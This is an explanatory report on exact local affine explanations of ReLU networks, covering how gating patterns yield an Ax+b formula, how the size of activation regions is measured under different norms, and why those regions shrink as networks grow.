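# The size of activation regions around real inputs and how far exact local explanations of ReLU networks hold

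## Exact affine explanations of ReLU networks

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a nonlinear function that returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a feedforward ReLU network, which is arranged in layers, each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and applies the ReLU to the total. The network as a whole is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into flat-sided pieces, and on each piece the network multiplies the input by one matrix and adds a constant. Gaines and Bi (2026) treat this as long established in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* and study how the pieces fit together.

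Most explanation methods approximate a network's behavior, but for a ReLU network one can write down the affine formula that the network applies to a given input, which reproduces the output exactly. The formula holds only on the piece of the input space that contains the input, so its usefulness as an explanation depends partly on how large that piece is.

### Gates

A unit's pre-activation is the number it computes before applying the ReLU. The unit's gate is on when the pre-activation is positive and off otherwise. Papers differ in how they label a pre-activation of exactly zero, but the unit outputs zero either way. The gating pattern at an input lists whether each hidden unit's gate is on or off. Most papers call this the activation pattern.

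The network is nonlinear only because its gates switch. Each unit multiplies its pre-activation by 1 while its gate is on and by 0 while it is off, and multiplying by a constant is linear. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (2019) identifies the gate with the derivative of the ReLU, which is also 1 or 0. The same list of zeros and ones therefore determines both how the network computes its output and what its gradient is.

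### From gates to a formula

The cleanest derivation is in Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*. For each layer they place the gates on the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros everywhere else, so that applying the ReLU to a layer becomes multiplying by D. Take two hidden layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and bias vectors c₁ and c₂, and an output layer with W₃ and c₃. Then

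first layer: z = W₁x + c₁, with outputs a = D₁z

second layer: u = W₂a + c₂, with outputs D₂u

network output: f(x) = W₃D₂u + c₃

Substituting the first line into the second, and the second into the third, gives

f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x + W₃D₂(W₂D₁c₁ + c₂) + c₃

The product in front of x is a single matrix A, and the terms after it add up to a constant b, so f(x) = Ax + b. This function is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, though authors in this area often call it "linear". With more layers, the products are longer but the function has the same form.

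With the earlier gates fixed, substituting through only the earlier layers gives each pre-activation as an affine function of the input x. The condition that a gate keeps its state is therefore a linear inequality in x. The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a convex polyhedron, called the activation region, and the network's output equals Ax + b everywhere in it.

If no pre-activation is exactly zero, the matrix A is also the gradient of f at x (or the Jacobian, which has one row of derivatives per output, if the network has several outputs). This is because a small enough change in x switches no gate, so D₁ and D₂ stay the same and the output changes by exactly A times the change in x. For a single output, one pass of ordinary backpropagation therefore gives A, and b is f(x) − Ax.

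A second way to compute A and b, used in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019), avoids backpropagation. It freezes the gates at their values for x, then feeds the frozen network an input of all zeros and, one at a time, inputs with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The output for the zero input is b, and subtracting b from each of the other outputs gives one column of A. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares matrix entries obtained from frozen gates with those from automatic differentiation and reports a largest absolute difference of 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

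### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two units in each of two hidden layers. The first layer's pre-activations are

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

Write a₁ and a₂ for their outputs after the ReLU. The second layer's pre-activations are

u₁ = a₁ − a₂ − 0.1 and u₂ = a₁ + a₂ − 1.5

and the network's output is f = 3 ReLU(u₁) + ReLU(u₂).

At the input x = (1.0, 0.6), z₁ is 0.6 and z₂ is 0.4. Both gates are on, so a₁ = 0.6 and a₂ = 0.4. Then u₁ = 0.1, so its gate is on, and u₂ = −0.5, so its gate is off. The output is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

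Now keep those four gates and leave x free. With both first-layer gates on, u₁ becomes (x₁ + x₂ − 1) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.1, which simplifies to 2x₂ − 1.1. The unit u₂ contributes nothing while its gate is off. So

f = 6x₂ − 3.3

throughout the activation region of (1.0, 0.6). In matrix terms A = (0, 6) and b = −3.3, and at x₂ = 0.6 the formula returns 0.3, as it should. The frozen-gate route agrees: the zero input gives −3.3, the input (1, 0) also gives −3.3, and (0, 1) gives 2.7, so the two columns of A are 0 and 6.

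### What people read off the matrix

Researchers read explanations from A before they used the exact formula as an explanation. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) starts from a score that is linear in the pixels of an image, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. For deep networks, it replaces the weights with the derivative of the class score at the image. Large entries mark the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. The resulting affine function is a first-order approximation of the score for deep networks in general, and is exact for a ReLU network inside one activation region.

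In the example, raising x₂ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.06, and changing x₁ has no effect, even though x₁ feeds both units of the first layer. Its two effects cancel in u₁, and the closed gate of u₂ blocks the only other path. An approximate method might have given x₁ a small spurious weight.

The affine map can also be used to measure how much each input contributed to the score, and then the constant matters. Multiplying each entry of A by its input gives 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 for x₂ and zero for x₁, a total twelve times the output of 0.3. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that gradient times input equals the output if the network has no biases, and that otherwise one has to add each bias multiplied by the output's gradient with respect to that bias. Here the biases are −1 for z₁ and −0.1 for u₁, and the output's gradient with respect to each is 3,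 which accounts for the difference of −3.3.

Sudjianto and colleagues, whose main case study is credit risk in home lending, also compare coefficients across regions. A feature with a large positive coefficient in most regions is important and raises the prediction. Large coefficients of mixed sign suggest a nonlinear effect or interactions with other features. By comparing regions, they implicitly concede that one region's formula may reveal little about the model as a whole.

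Newer work still builds on the formula. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) constructs linear models from selected paths of hidden units to explain particular parts of an input. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) uses the linear model defined by an input's active units as a local stand-in for the network.

### OpenBox and the claim of consistency

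In *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) make the most explicit case for using such formulas as explanations. They objected that existing methods were not guaranteed to describe the network's actual behaviour, and could give very different explanations for two images that look the same to a person. They wanted interpretations to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning that similar inputs get similar interpretations.

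Their method, OpenBox, runs each training example through the network and records its gating pattern. When a pattern is new, OpenBox computes A and b by the layerwise substitution above and stores them with the inequalities that bound the region. It reuses the stored formula for later inputs with the same pattern. A classifier ends with a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, so the affine formula gives the scores before the softmax. Chu and colleagues call the entries in a class's row of A that class's decision features. They also interpret the coefficients of the bounding inequalities to explain why an input falls in one region rather than a neighboring one.

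The tests used two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing. The first pair was ankle boots and bags, and the second was coats and pullovers. OpenBox's predictions matched the network's on every image, as guaranteed. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's predictions on perturbed copies of the input, gave predictions that differed slightly from the network's on the first pair and substantially on the second. Chu and colleagues also set each method's most heavily weighted pixels to zero, which changed the predictions more for OpenBox's pixels than for LIME's. This is decent evidence that the weights are meaningful, though zeroing pixels can switch gates, and the exactness guarantee then no longer covers the altered image.

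Consistency is defined for similar inputs, but OpenBox guarantees it only for inputs in the same region, which is why Chu and colleagues call the method "group-wise consistent". Two nearly identical images on opposite sides of a boundary get different formulas, and the proof doesn't limit how different they can be. To see how often this happens, Chu and colleagues sampled 600 test images from each pair of classes, found each image's nearest neighbour, and compared the two explanations by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists of coefficients point the same way. The similarity was 1 for about half of the images. OpenBox did better than LIME on all of the images, but its guarantee did not apply to the other half.

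The networks in that test were also tiny, with 784 inputs but only ten hidden units, eight in one layer and two in the next. Ten units allow 1,024 activation patterns, and Chu and colleagues counted 78 for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers. When they retrained the second network with constraints that kept its weights sparse and non-negative, a single region held more than 98% of the training images. By contrast, a network with 160 hidden units produced 7,423 different patterns on the roughly 7,900 training records in Sudjianto and colleagues' credit data. Most of those records share their formula with no other record, so group-wise consistency applies to very few of them.

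### Exact at a point, exact in a region

Reproducing the output at x is not enough to justify these formulas, because other formulas can do that too. In the worked example, the matrix (0.3, 0) with a constant of zero also returns 0.3 at (1.0, 0.6), but it attributes the whole output to the first input, which has no effect. The matrix (0, 6) with a constant of −3.3 is a better explanation because it remains correct when x moves within its activation region.

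Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, fixes the nonlinear terms of models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 3 at their values for one input sequence, and so obtains matrices that reproduce the model's output embedding with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶. Golden notes that the match holds only at that input and not in its neighbourhood, because these terms vary continuously with the input. In a ReLU network, by contrast, the gates stay constant until a pre-activation crosses zero, so the affine formula also holds for nearby inputs. But this neighbourhood may be small. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) cautions that a network that reduces to a linear function at a point can still have unstable values and gradients around it.

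Measuring how far an input can change without leaving its activation region requires a norm, a rule that assigns a single size to a list of coordinate changes. Three norms are standard.

- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes. A budget of 0.1 lets a change spend all of it on one coordinate or spread it thinly over many.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares.
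- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. A budget of 0.1 lets every coordinate move by 0.1 at the same time.

Moving from (1.0, 0.6) to (1.03, 0.64) is a change of 0.07 in ℓ1, 0.05 in ℓ2 and 0.04 in ℓ∞. The choice of norm makes little difference with two inputs but a large one with 784 pixels, where shifting every pixel by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in ℓ∞, 0.28 in ℓ2 and 7.84 in ℓ1. The inputs within a given distance of x form a ball, which in two dimensions is a diamond for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞.

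The formula f = 6x₂ − 3.3 does not hold everywhere. At the origin it gives −3.3, but the network returns 0, and its output can never be negative because it is a sum of ReLU outputs with positive weights. At least one gate must therefore switch between (1.0, 0.6) and the origin. How far can x move, in a given direction or within a ball of a given norm, before the first gate switches?

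## How the size of an activation region is measured

On the straight line from (1.0, 0.6) to the origin, the first gate switches one twelfth of the way along. It belongs to u₁, whose formula 2x₂ − 1.1 reaches zero when x₂ falls from 0.6 to 0.55. Every pre-activation has a formula of this kind inside the activation region:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

u₁ = 2x₂ − 1.1

u₂ = 2x₁ − 2.5

Each gate switches where its formula equals zero. These points form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, so with two inputs it is a line. The radius of the region at x is the distance from x to the nearest of these hyperplanes.

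### The radius formula

Let z be a unit's pre-activation at x, and let w be its gradient, the list of its derivatives with respect to the inputs. As long as no gate switches, changing the input by δ changes the pre-activation by w·δ, the sum of the products of matching entries. The pre-activation changes fastest along the gradient, by ‖w‖₂ for each unit of ℓ2 distance, so bringing it to zero takes a move of at least |z| / ‖w‖₂. Lee and colleagues take the smallest of these distances over all hidden units:

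ℓ2 radius = min |z| / ‖w‖₂

The proof is that the region is a convex polyhedron, so a ball centred on x fits inside it exactly when every hyperplane that bounds it is at least the ball's radius from x.

A pre-activation close to zero does not by itself mean that the input is close to the boundary where the unit switches on or off. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles both z and w, but it changes neither the network's output nor the input's distance from that boundary.

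The denominator changes for other norms. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) derive the general formula in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* from Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A move δ that brings the pre-activation z to zero has |w·δ| = |z|, so its length ‖δ‖_p is at least |z| / ‖w‖_q, and some move attains this bound. The norm in the denominator is called the dual of the norm that measures the move. An ℓ∞ radius therefore uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, because moving every pixel at once by up to 0.01 can change the pre-activation by up to 0.01 times the sum of the absolute derivatives. An ℓ1 radius uses the ℓ∞ norm, because a move of a given ℓ1 length changes the pre-activation most when it changes only the input with the largest absolute derivative.

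The four units of the example have these distances from (1.0, 0.6):

| Unit | Pre-activation | Gradient | ℓ1 distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.6 | (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.424 | 0.3 |
| z₂ | 0.4 | (1, −1) | 0.4 | 0.283 | 0.2 |
| u₁ | 0.1 | (0, 2) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| u₂ | −0.5 | (2, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The radius is 0.05 in all three norms only because u₁ depends on a single input here. A published radius is hard to interpret without knowing the norm, because the distances can differ widely. If a gradient has 784 equal entries, the ℓ2 distance to its hyperplane is 28 times the ℓ∞ distance, and the ℓ1 distance is 28 times the ℓ2 distance.

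### Why the hyperplanes of deeper units can be used

This argument appears to have a gap, because the formula u₁ = 2x₂ − 1.1 holds only while both first-layer gates are on. At (0.2, 0.55) the formula gives zero, but both gates are off there and u₁ is actually −0.1. The true boundary of u₁ follows the line x₂ = 0.55 only as far as (0.55, 0.55), where the gate of z₂ switches, and then follows x₁ + x₂ = 1.1.

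Researchers call such a boundary a bent hyperplane. Rolnick and Körding (2019) prove in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that, in almost all networks that satisfy an assumption about their linear regions, a unit's boundary bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. So for any unit beyond the first layer, the radius formula measures the distance to a flat hyperplane, parts of which may not be a boundary.

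The minimum is correct even though hyperplanes farther away may be in the wrong place. Suppose x moves along a straight line. All the formulas hold until the first gate switches, so that gate switches where its own formula reaches zero. No other formula can reach zero earlier, because that unit's gate would then have switched first. Rolnick and Körding use the same fact in a method for recovering a network's weights from its outputs. To find the closest boundary along a line, they compute every unit's hyperplane as if it crossed the current region and take the closest one, which is a real boundary even when some of the others don't cross the region.

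The formal proof builds the region layer by layer. Each layer's gates cut a smaller polyhedron out of the one the earlier layers left. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, developed this construction independently of Lee and colleagues.

Some hyperplanes never touch the region. The example region is the triangle with corners (0.55, 0.55), (1.25, 0.55) and (1.25, 1.25), and its three sides come from z₂, u₁ and u₂. The hyperplane of z₁ is the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, which passes just outside the corner (0.55, 0.55), where x₁ + x₂ = 1.1. The condition that z₁ stay positive is redundant because the other three conditions guarantee it.

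Redundant hyperplanes do not affect the result of the radius formula, because any path from x to such a hyperplane leaves the region on the way. They therefore do not need to be identified and removed, which saves a great deal of computation. To test whether one condition is redundant, Zhang and Wu loosen it slightly and solve a linear program (maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear inequalities) to see whether the remaining conditions still enforce it. Their networks have 3,072 hidden units, so one region requires 3,072 linear programs. They skipped this step in their own analysis because of the time it would have taken.

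### Computing the gradients

A single forward pass gives every pre-activation, so the numerators take little compute. The denominators require the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to the input, and backpropagation computes these gradients one unit at a time.

Lee and colleagues get all the hidden units' gradients from the gate-frozen network described earlier. The passes that give the columns of A also run through the hidden layers, so they give these gradients in the same way. With D inputs this takes D + 1 forward passes, which can run as a single batch, so the example needs three. In the frozen network, u₁ is −1.1 for the zero input, −1.1 for (1, 0) and 0.9 for (0, 1), so its gradient is (0, 2). The frozen gates let negative numbers through. For the zero input, z₁ is −1, and the frozen network passes on −1 where a real ReLU would return zero.

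Lee and colleagues count one batch of matrix multiplications as one operation and assume that parallel computation adds no overhead. Their method then takes 2M operations for a network with M hidden layers, including the pass that finds the gating pattern. Backpropagation takes 2i operations for each unit in layer i. Their network for MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, has four hidden layers of 300 units, so their method takes 8 operations and backpropagation takes 6,000. The actual speedup is smaller because parallel computation does add overhead. A training step whose loss requires every unit's gradient took about 0.027 seconds with the frozen network and 0.31 seconds with backpropagation, which is about 12 times as long.

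The number of passes grows with the size of the input, which limits the method. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs. For images of that size, Lee and colleagues thought exact radii would take too much computation without a cluster of graphics processors, so they sampled gradients at nearby points instead. For fully connected networks, another method computes each layer's gradients by multiplying the previous layer's gradients by the gates and the current layer's weights. It works poorly for convolutional layers because it requires writing out each convolution as a large explicit matrix.

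#### Binary search for ℓ1 balls

Lee and colleagues found ℓ1 radii without using gradients. An ℓ1 ball in D dimensions has 2D corners, each reached from the centre by moving up or down one coordinate by the ball's radius. The activation region is convex, so if it contains all the corners, it contains the whole ball. In each of the 2D directions, they increased the step until the gating pattern changed. They then repeatedly halved the interval between the largest step known to keep the pattern and the smallest known to change it, until the interval was shorter than 10⁻⁷. The smallest result over all directions is the ℓ1 radius. In the example, the pattern holds for distances of 0.25 to the right, 0.4 to the left, 0.4 upwards and 0.05 downwards, so the radius is again 0.05.

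The search uses only ordinary forward passes. For a 784-pixel image and a starting interval of length 1, it takes 24 halvings in each of 1,568 directions, or about 38,000 passes. Using the frozen network takes 785 passes, after which the dual-norm formula gives the radius in any norm. Checking corners is infeasible for ℓ∞ because a ball in 784 dimensions has 2⁷⁸⁴ of them, so the formula of Croce and colleagues is a real advance for that norm.

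#### Other layer types

The theory for fully connected layers also covers convolutional layers, because a convolution is a fully connected layer with most weights set to zero. After training, batch normalisation, which rescales pre-activations, is equivalent to changing the weights.

A max-pooling unit outputs the largest of its N inputs, so the network stays affine only while the same input remains the largest. This adds N − 1 conditions per unit, one for each of the other inputs, so a pool over a 3-by-3 patch adds eight. Each condition's hyperplane is where the largest input and one other tie. Its distance from the data point is the difference between their values divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients. Lee and colleagues recommend average-pooling or convolutions with larger steps, which add no conditions, and they replaced the max-pooling layer in their own image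 network. If a network keeps its max-pooling, a radius calculated from the ReLU gates alone is too large.

### Inradius and reach

The radius depends on where x lies inside the region, and x = (1.0, 0.6) is close to the bottom edge of its triangle. The inradius doesn't depend on x, because it is the radius of the largest ball that fits anywhere in the region. For this triangle, the inradius is about 0.205, about four times the radius at x, and the ball is centred near (1.045, 0.755).

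The inradius can be found by solving a linear program whose unknowns are the ball's centre c and radius r. The program maximises r, subject to c lying on the correct side of every hyperplane and at least r away from it. Multiplying each constraint by ‖w‖₂, the fixed norm of that hyperplane's normal vector w, makes it linear in c and r.

Zhang and Wu solve this program for MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. They also require the ball to stay within every pixel's permitted range. Each program therefore has 3,072 conditions from gates and 1,568 from pixels. Without the pixel limits, the program might have no finite answer, because some activation regions extend to infinity. Zhang and Wu warn that a region with a small inradius is narrow but can still be long.

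The radius formula leaves out the limits on pixel values because an image with a completely black pixel is already at the edge of the permitted range, and its radius would be zero if that edge counted as a boundary. Without those limits, the ball that the formula describes can contain points that are not valid images. Lee and colleagues report distances for pixels between 0 and 1, but Zhang and Wu's pixels run from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance. A radius from one paper and an inradius from another are therefore not directly comparable.

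The reach is the distance from x to the edge of its region in a given direction, and it can be used to check whether the formula at x still holds for a particular changed input. Let v be a direction of length 1. Along v a unit's pre-activation changes at the rate w·v, so it reaches zero after a distance of −z / (w·v) if that number is positive, and never if it is negative or w·v is zero. The reach is the smallest of these positive distances over all units. From (1.0, 0.6) it is 0.05 straight down, 0.4 straight up, and about 0.70 towards the corner at (1.25, 1.25), the farthest point of the region. The radius is the smallest reach in any direction, and here the largest reach is about fourteen times the radius.

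The gap between the radius and the distance to a boundary in a random direction can be wider when there are many inputs. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given unit's gradient, with a component along it that is typically about 1/28 of its length. The distance to that unit's hyperplane in the random direction is then about 28 times the shortest distance. The distance to the first boundary increases by less than this, because the path may meet one of thousands of other hyperplanes first. Still, the radius is the distance in the least favourable direction, and a change chosen without regard to the gates will usually go further before it meets a boundary.

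Volume would summarize a region's size in one number, but computing the volume of a polyhedron from its inequalities is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Zhang and Wu use a rough substitute called distortion. For each class, they find the point in the region where the network gives that class the highest probability. Distortion is the distance from the input to the farthest of these points. Since all of the points lie in the region, distortion can understate how far the region extends but cannot overstate it.

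### Activation regions and linear regions

The gating pattern can change without changing the output formula. In the same small network, the input (1.0, 0.2) turns both first-layer gates on and leaves both second-layer gates off, so the output is zero. The nearest hyperplane is that of z₁, at a distance of 0.141. Crossing it turns off the gate of z₁, but the output stays zero because both second-layer gates are still off. The output first becomes positive at a distance of 0.25, where the gate of u₂ turns on. The exact affine explanation therefore holds to almost twice the radius.

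The radius is therefore only a lower bound on how far the formula holds. The linear region, the largest connected set on which the network computes one affine function, can contain several activation regions. Rolnick and Körding assume that this never happens, but note that the assumption fails when a whole layer is off for some inputs, as in this example.

It is less clear how loose the bound is in practice. Lee and colleagues counted the distinct gating patterns and the distinct matrices A among the 10,000 MNIST test images. The two counts were equal for every network they report, so no two images had different patterns but the same matrix. This suggests that different activation regions usually have different formulas. But the images are mostly far apart, so the test doesn't show whether regions that touch ever share a formula.

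Papers are hard to compare because they use the same terms differently. Lee and colleagues use "linear region" for an activation region in this report's terms, and "complete linear region" for a linear region. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) found six non-equivalent definitions in use. They illustrate the differences with a small network that takes inputs x and y and computes max(−y, min(0, −x)).

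| Name | What counts as one region | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same gating pattern | 8 |
| Proper activation region | An activation region of full dimension, which excludes mere lines and points | 6 |
| Convex region | One piece of a division into convex polyhedra, with the function affine on each and as few pieces as possible | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest open connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
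| Closed connected region | A largest connected set on which the function is affine, edges included | 3 |
| Affine region | A largest set on which the function is affine, even if it is in several parts | 3 |

The count never increases from one row of the table to the next. The open and closed versions differ at the edges. In the example, the formulas 0 and −y agree on the half-line where y = 0 and x is positive, so this half-line belongs to two closed regions. Such overlaps have no volume and do not affect the explanation of an ordinary input.

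Stargalla and colleagues list twenty earlier papers, eleven of which use more than one of the definitions. They attribute some confusion and a few minor errors to this, including a published proof that works for a different definition from the one stated. They do not recommend a single definition, but ask researchers to say which one they use.

For explanations, the important difference is that the top two rows concern activation regions, whose number and shape depend on how the network is built, while the other four definitions depend only on the function it computes. Suppose someone adds a first-layer unit with pre-activation x₁ − 0.99 and outgoing weights of zero to the worked example. The network still computes the same function, and its linear regions are unchanged, but the radius at (1.0, 0.6) falls from 0.05 to 0.01. A small radius shows that some gate is close to switching, but not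 whether the explanation changes there. One has to compare the formulas on the two sides of the boundary to find out.

Measuring linear regions directly would be better, but it is hard in general. Stargalla and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one linear region is NP-hard, so an efficient method that always works is very unlikely to exist. With one hidden layer, the question is easy. This is a worst-case result, and researchers can still compare the formulas on either side of a single boundary. The result helps explain why they measure activation regions instead, which requires only pre-activations and gradients.

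### How many neighbours a region has

Two activation regions are neighbours if they share a face, in which case their gating patterns differ in one gate. The triangle in the example has three neighbours, across the boundaries of z₂, u₁ and u₂. The explanation at (1.0, 0.6) is no longer guaranteed to hold if the input moves into any of them.

Gaines and Bi prove that regions in a fully connected ReLU network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, whatever the network's width and depth. The bound holds even though every hidden unit contributes a boundary, and it applies to all weights except a set with probability zero. A d-dimensional cube has 2d faces, so the average region has no more faces than a cube.

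The proof removes one unit at a time, starting from the last layer. Let R be the number of regions and F the number of faces. Every face borders two regions, so the average number of neighbours is 2F/R, and showing that F ≤ dR is enough to bound this average by 2d. Suppose removing one last-layer unit leaves R′ regions and F′ faces. When the unit is restored, the boundaries of the other units cut its boundary into P pieces, and each piece splits one region in two, so R = R′ + P. These pieces are new faces, and the new boundary also splits old faces in two, Q times in all, so F = F′ + P + Q. The new boundary is an arrangement of the same type with one dimension fewer, so if the result holds for smaller cases, Q ≤ (d − 1)P and F′ ≤ dR′. Therefore F ≤ dR′ + P + (d − 1)P = d(R′ + P) = dR.

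Every region has at least d neighbours, or at least as many as there are first-layer units if that number is smaller.

Gaines and Bi checked the bound by listing every region of small networks trained on artificial data. With four inputs, the bound is 8. A network with a single hidden layer of four units had 16 regions with 4 neighbours each. Networks with four layers of 16 units averaged about 624,000 regions and 7.85 neighbours per region. With five inputs and the same layers, networks had about 5 million regions and an average of 9.80 neighbours, just under the bound of 10. Gaines and Bi prove that the average converges to 2d as a network with one hidden layer becomes wider.

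A fully connected network with 784 inputs and 3,072 hidden units, the size that Zhang and Wu used, has at most 1,568 neighbours per region on average. This means that an average of at least 1,504 of the 3,072 hyperplanes are redundant for a region, because they do not touch it.

However, the average covers all regions, most of which contain no data. Most regions have slightly fewer than 2d neighbours, but a tail of regions have many more. In three networks trained on real data, Gaines and Bi found that the regions containing training points tended to be in this tail. Only the test on Californian house prices used the network's actual inputs. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they studied the last few layers, starting from a hidden representation with five or ten dimensions. They could not list all the regions for house prices or CIFAR-10 and stopped the search at 8 million, so in those two tests they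 compared the regions containing training points only with regions near the starting point of the search.

Gaines and Bi do not have a full explanation for this pattern. A high face count means that more gates than average can be the first to switch around real inputs. It doesn't make a region small, since a large polyhedron can have as many faces as a tiny one.

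## Why regions shrink as networks grow

The radius is the smallest of N distances, one for each hidden unit. With more units, the smallest distance is likely to be closer to zero. A simple random model shows how fast the radius falls as N grows.

### A model with independent gates

The model makes four assumptions.

- At the input, the N pre-activations are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
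- Every unit's gradient has an ℓ2 length of 1.
- The gradients point in independent, uniformly random directions in a d-dimensional input space, whatever the pre-activations are.
- N and d are both large.

Because every gradient has length 1, the distance to a unit's hyperplane is |z|. The standard normal density at zero is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so |z| is below a small distance ε with probability 2 × 0.399ε, or about 0.798ε. The probability that all N hyperplanes are farther away than ε is

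(1 − 0.798ε)^N ≈ e^(−0.798Nε)

The radius therefore follows an exponential distribution with rate 0.798N, and its mean is the inverse of that rate:

mean radius ≈ √(π/2) / N ≈ 1.25/N

The number of input dimensions has no effect on this result, but it does affect the reach in a random direction. Let v be a random direction of length 1. Moving a distance t along v changes a pre-activation by t(w·v). The gate switches on the way if the pre-activation started within t|w·v| of zero and on the side from which v leads towards zero, which has probability 0.399t|w·v|. In many dimensions w·v is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so |w·v| averages √(2/π)/√d. Multiplying this by 1/√(2π) gives an average switching probability of t/(π√d) for each unit. With N units, gates switch at a rate of N/(π√d) per unit of distance, so

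mean reach in a random direction ≈ π√d / N

The table applies both formulas to the sizes of three networks described above and of a hypothetical large network that takes 224 by 224 pixel colour images.

| Network | N | d | Mean radius | Mean reach in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues' clothing classifier | 10 | 784 | 0.125 | 8.8 |
| Lee and colleagues' digit classifier | 1,200 | 784 | 0.001 | 0.073 |
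| Zhang and Wu's digit classifier | 3,072 | 784 | 0.0004 | 0.029 |
| Invented large image network | 10,000,000 | 150,528 | 0.0000001 | 0.0001 |

With 784 inputs, the mean reach in a random direction is about 70 times the mean radius, compared with a factor of 28 for a single hyperplane. The ratio is larger because half of the hyperplanes lie behind the moving input, which doubles it, and because |w·v| averages slightly less than 1/28, which multiplies it by another 1.25. Adding hyperplanes does not change the ratio, because it shortens both distances in the same proportion.

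In this model, the radius follows an exponential distribution, so it varies widely between inputs. About one input in ten has a radius below a tenth of the mean, and about one in twenty has a radius more than three times the mean.

Every distance in the table must also be multiplied by s/g, where s is the standard deviation of the pre-activations and g is the length of their gradients. This ratio follows from results for randomly initialised networks that Hanin and Rolnick (2019) use in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*. With the usual scaling of the weights, the mean squared gradient length is 2, and with small biases the mean squared pre-activation is twice the mean squared input coordinate. So s/g is roughly the root mean square of the input's coordinates. For an image whose pixels have a root mean square of 0.3, the distances are about 0.3 times those in the table.

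The least realistic assumption is independence. Two units with nearly the same weights have nearly the same hyperplane, so adding the second barely reduces the distance to the nearest boundary. Training can also move pre-activations away from zero or make gradients larger. Even so, the average distances Hanin and Rolnick measured in trained networks stayed between 0.4/N and 1.5/N.

### Boundary volume grows with the number of units

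Hanin and Rolnick's theorem does not require the gates to be independent. The theorem was a surprise because earlier theory had emphasised how many regions a deep network can have. For example, Telgarsky constructed a network that produces a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units. If ordinary networks were like this, regions could shrink exponentially with depth. But most of this structure disappeared when Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network.

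They therefore studied the average over networks with random weights and biases. They measured the boundaries between regions rather than counting the regions. A boundary has a length when the network has two inputs, an area when it has three, and a (d − 1)-dimensional volume when it has d. They proved that the average boundary volume inside a fixed part of the input space is proportional to N, so depth matters mainly because deeper networks tend to have more units.

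The theorem gives an exact formula. Write a unit's pre-activation as z(x) − b, where z(x) is the weighted sum and b is a threshold equal to minus the bias. Let ρ be the probability density of b. Then the expected boundary volume per unit of input volume at x is

the sum over units of E[‖∇z(x)‖₂ · ρ(z(x))]

where E denotes the average over the random weights and biases. To see why, move x a tiny distance δ along the unit's gradient. The weighted sum z rises by ‖∇z‖₂δ, and the gate switches if b lies in the interval that z has passed through. The probability of this is ‖∇z‖₂δ times the density of b there. Long gradients and concentrated biases therefore both produce more boundary.

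The sum includes a unit only if a path of active units connects it to the output, since switching any other gate leaves the output unchanged. The theorem therefore concerns the boundaries of linear regions rather than activation regions. In a wide, randomly initialised network the difference is tiny, because the probability that a unit has no active path to the output is at most the sum of 2^(−width) over the layers.

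The formula makes two technical assumptions. The weights must have a joint probability density, and so must the biases given all the other parameters. This excludes special arrangements such as two units that are always identical. To get from the formula to a bound proportional to N, Hanin and Rolnick also assume that the weights and biases are independent, and they use two constants:

- C_grad bounds the average length of the units' gradients.
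- C_bias is the highest value that any bias density reaches.

The expected boundary volume per unit of input volume is then at most a constant times C_grad · C_bias · N. For a ReLU network with the usual initialisation, C_grad depends on the architecture only through the sum of 1/width over the layers. The sum is 0.003 for three layers of 1,024 units and 2 for twenty layers of ten units, so C_grad can be much larger for deep, narrow networks.

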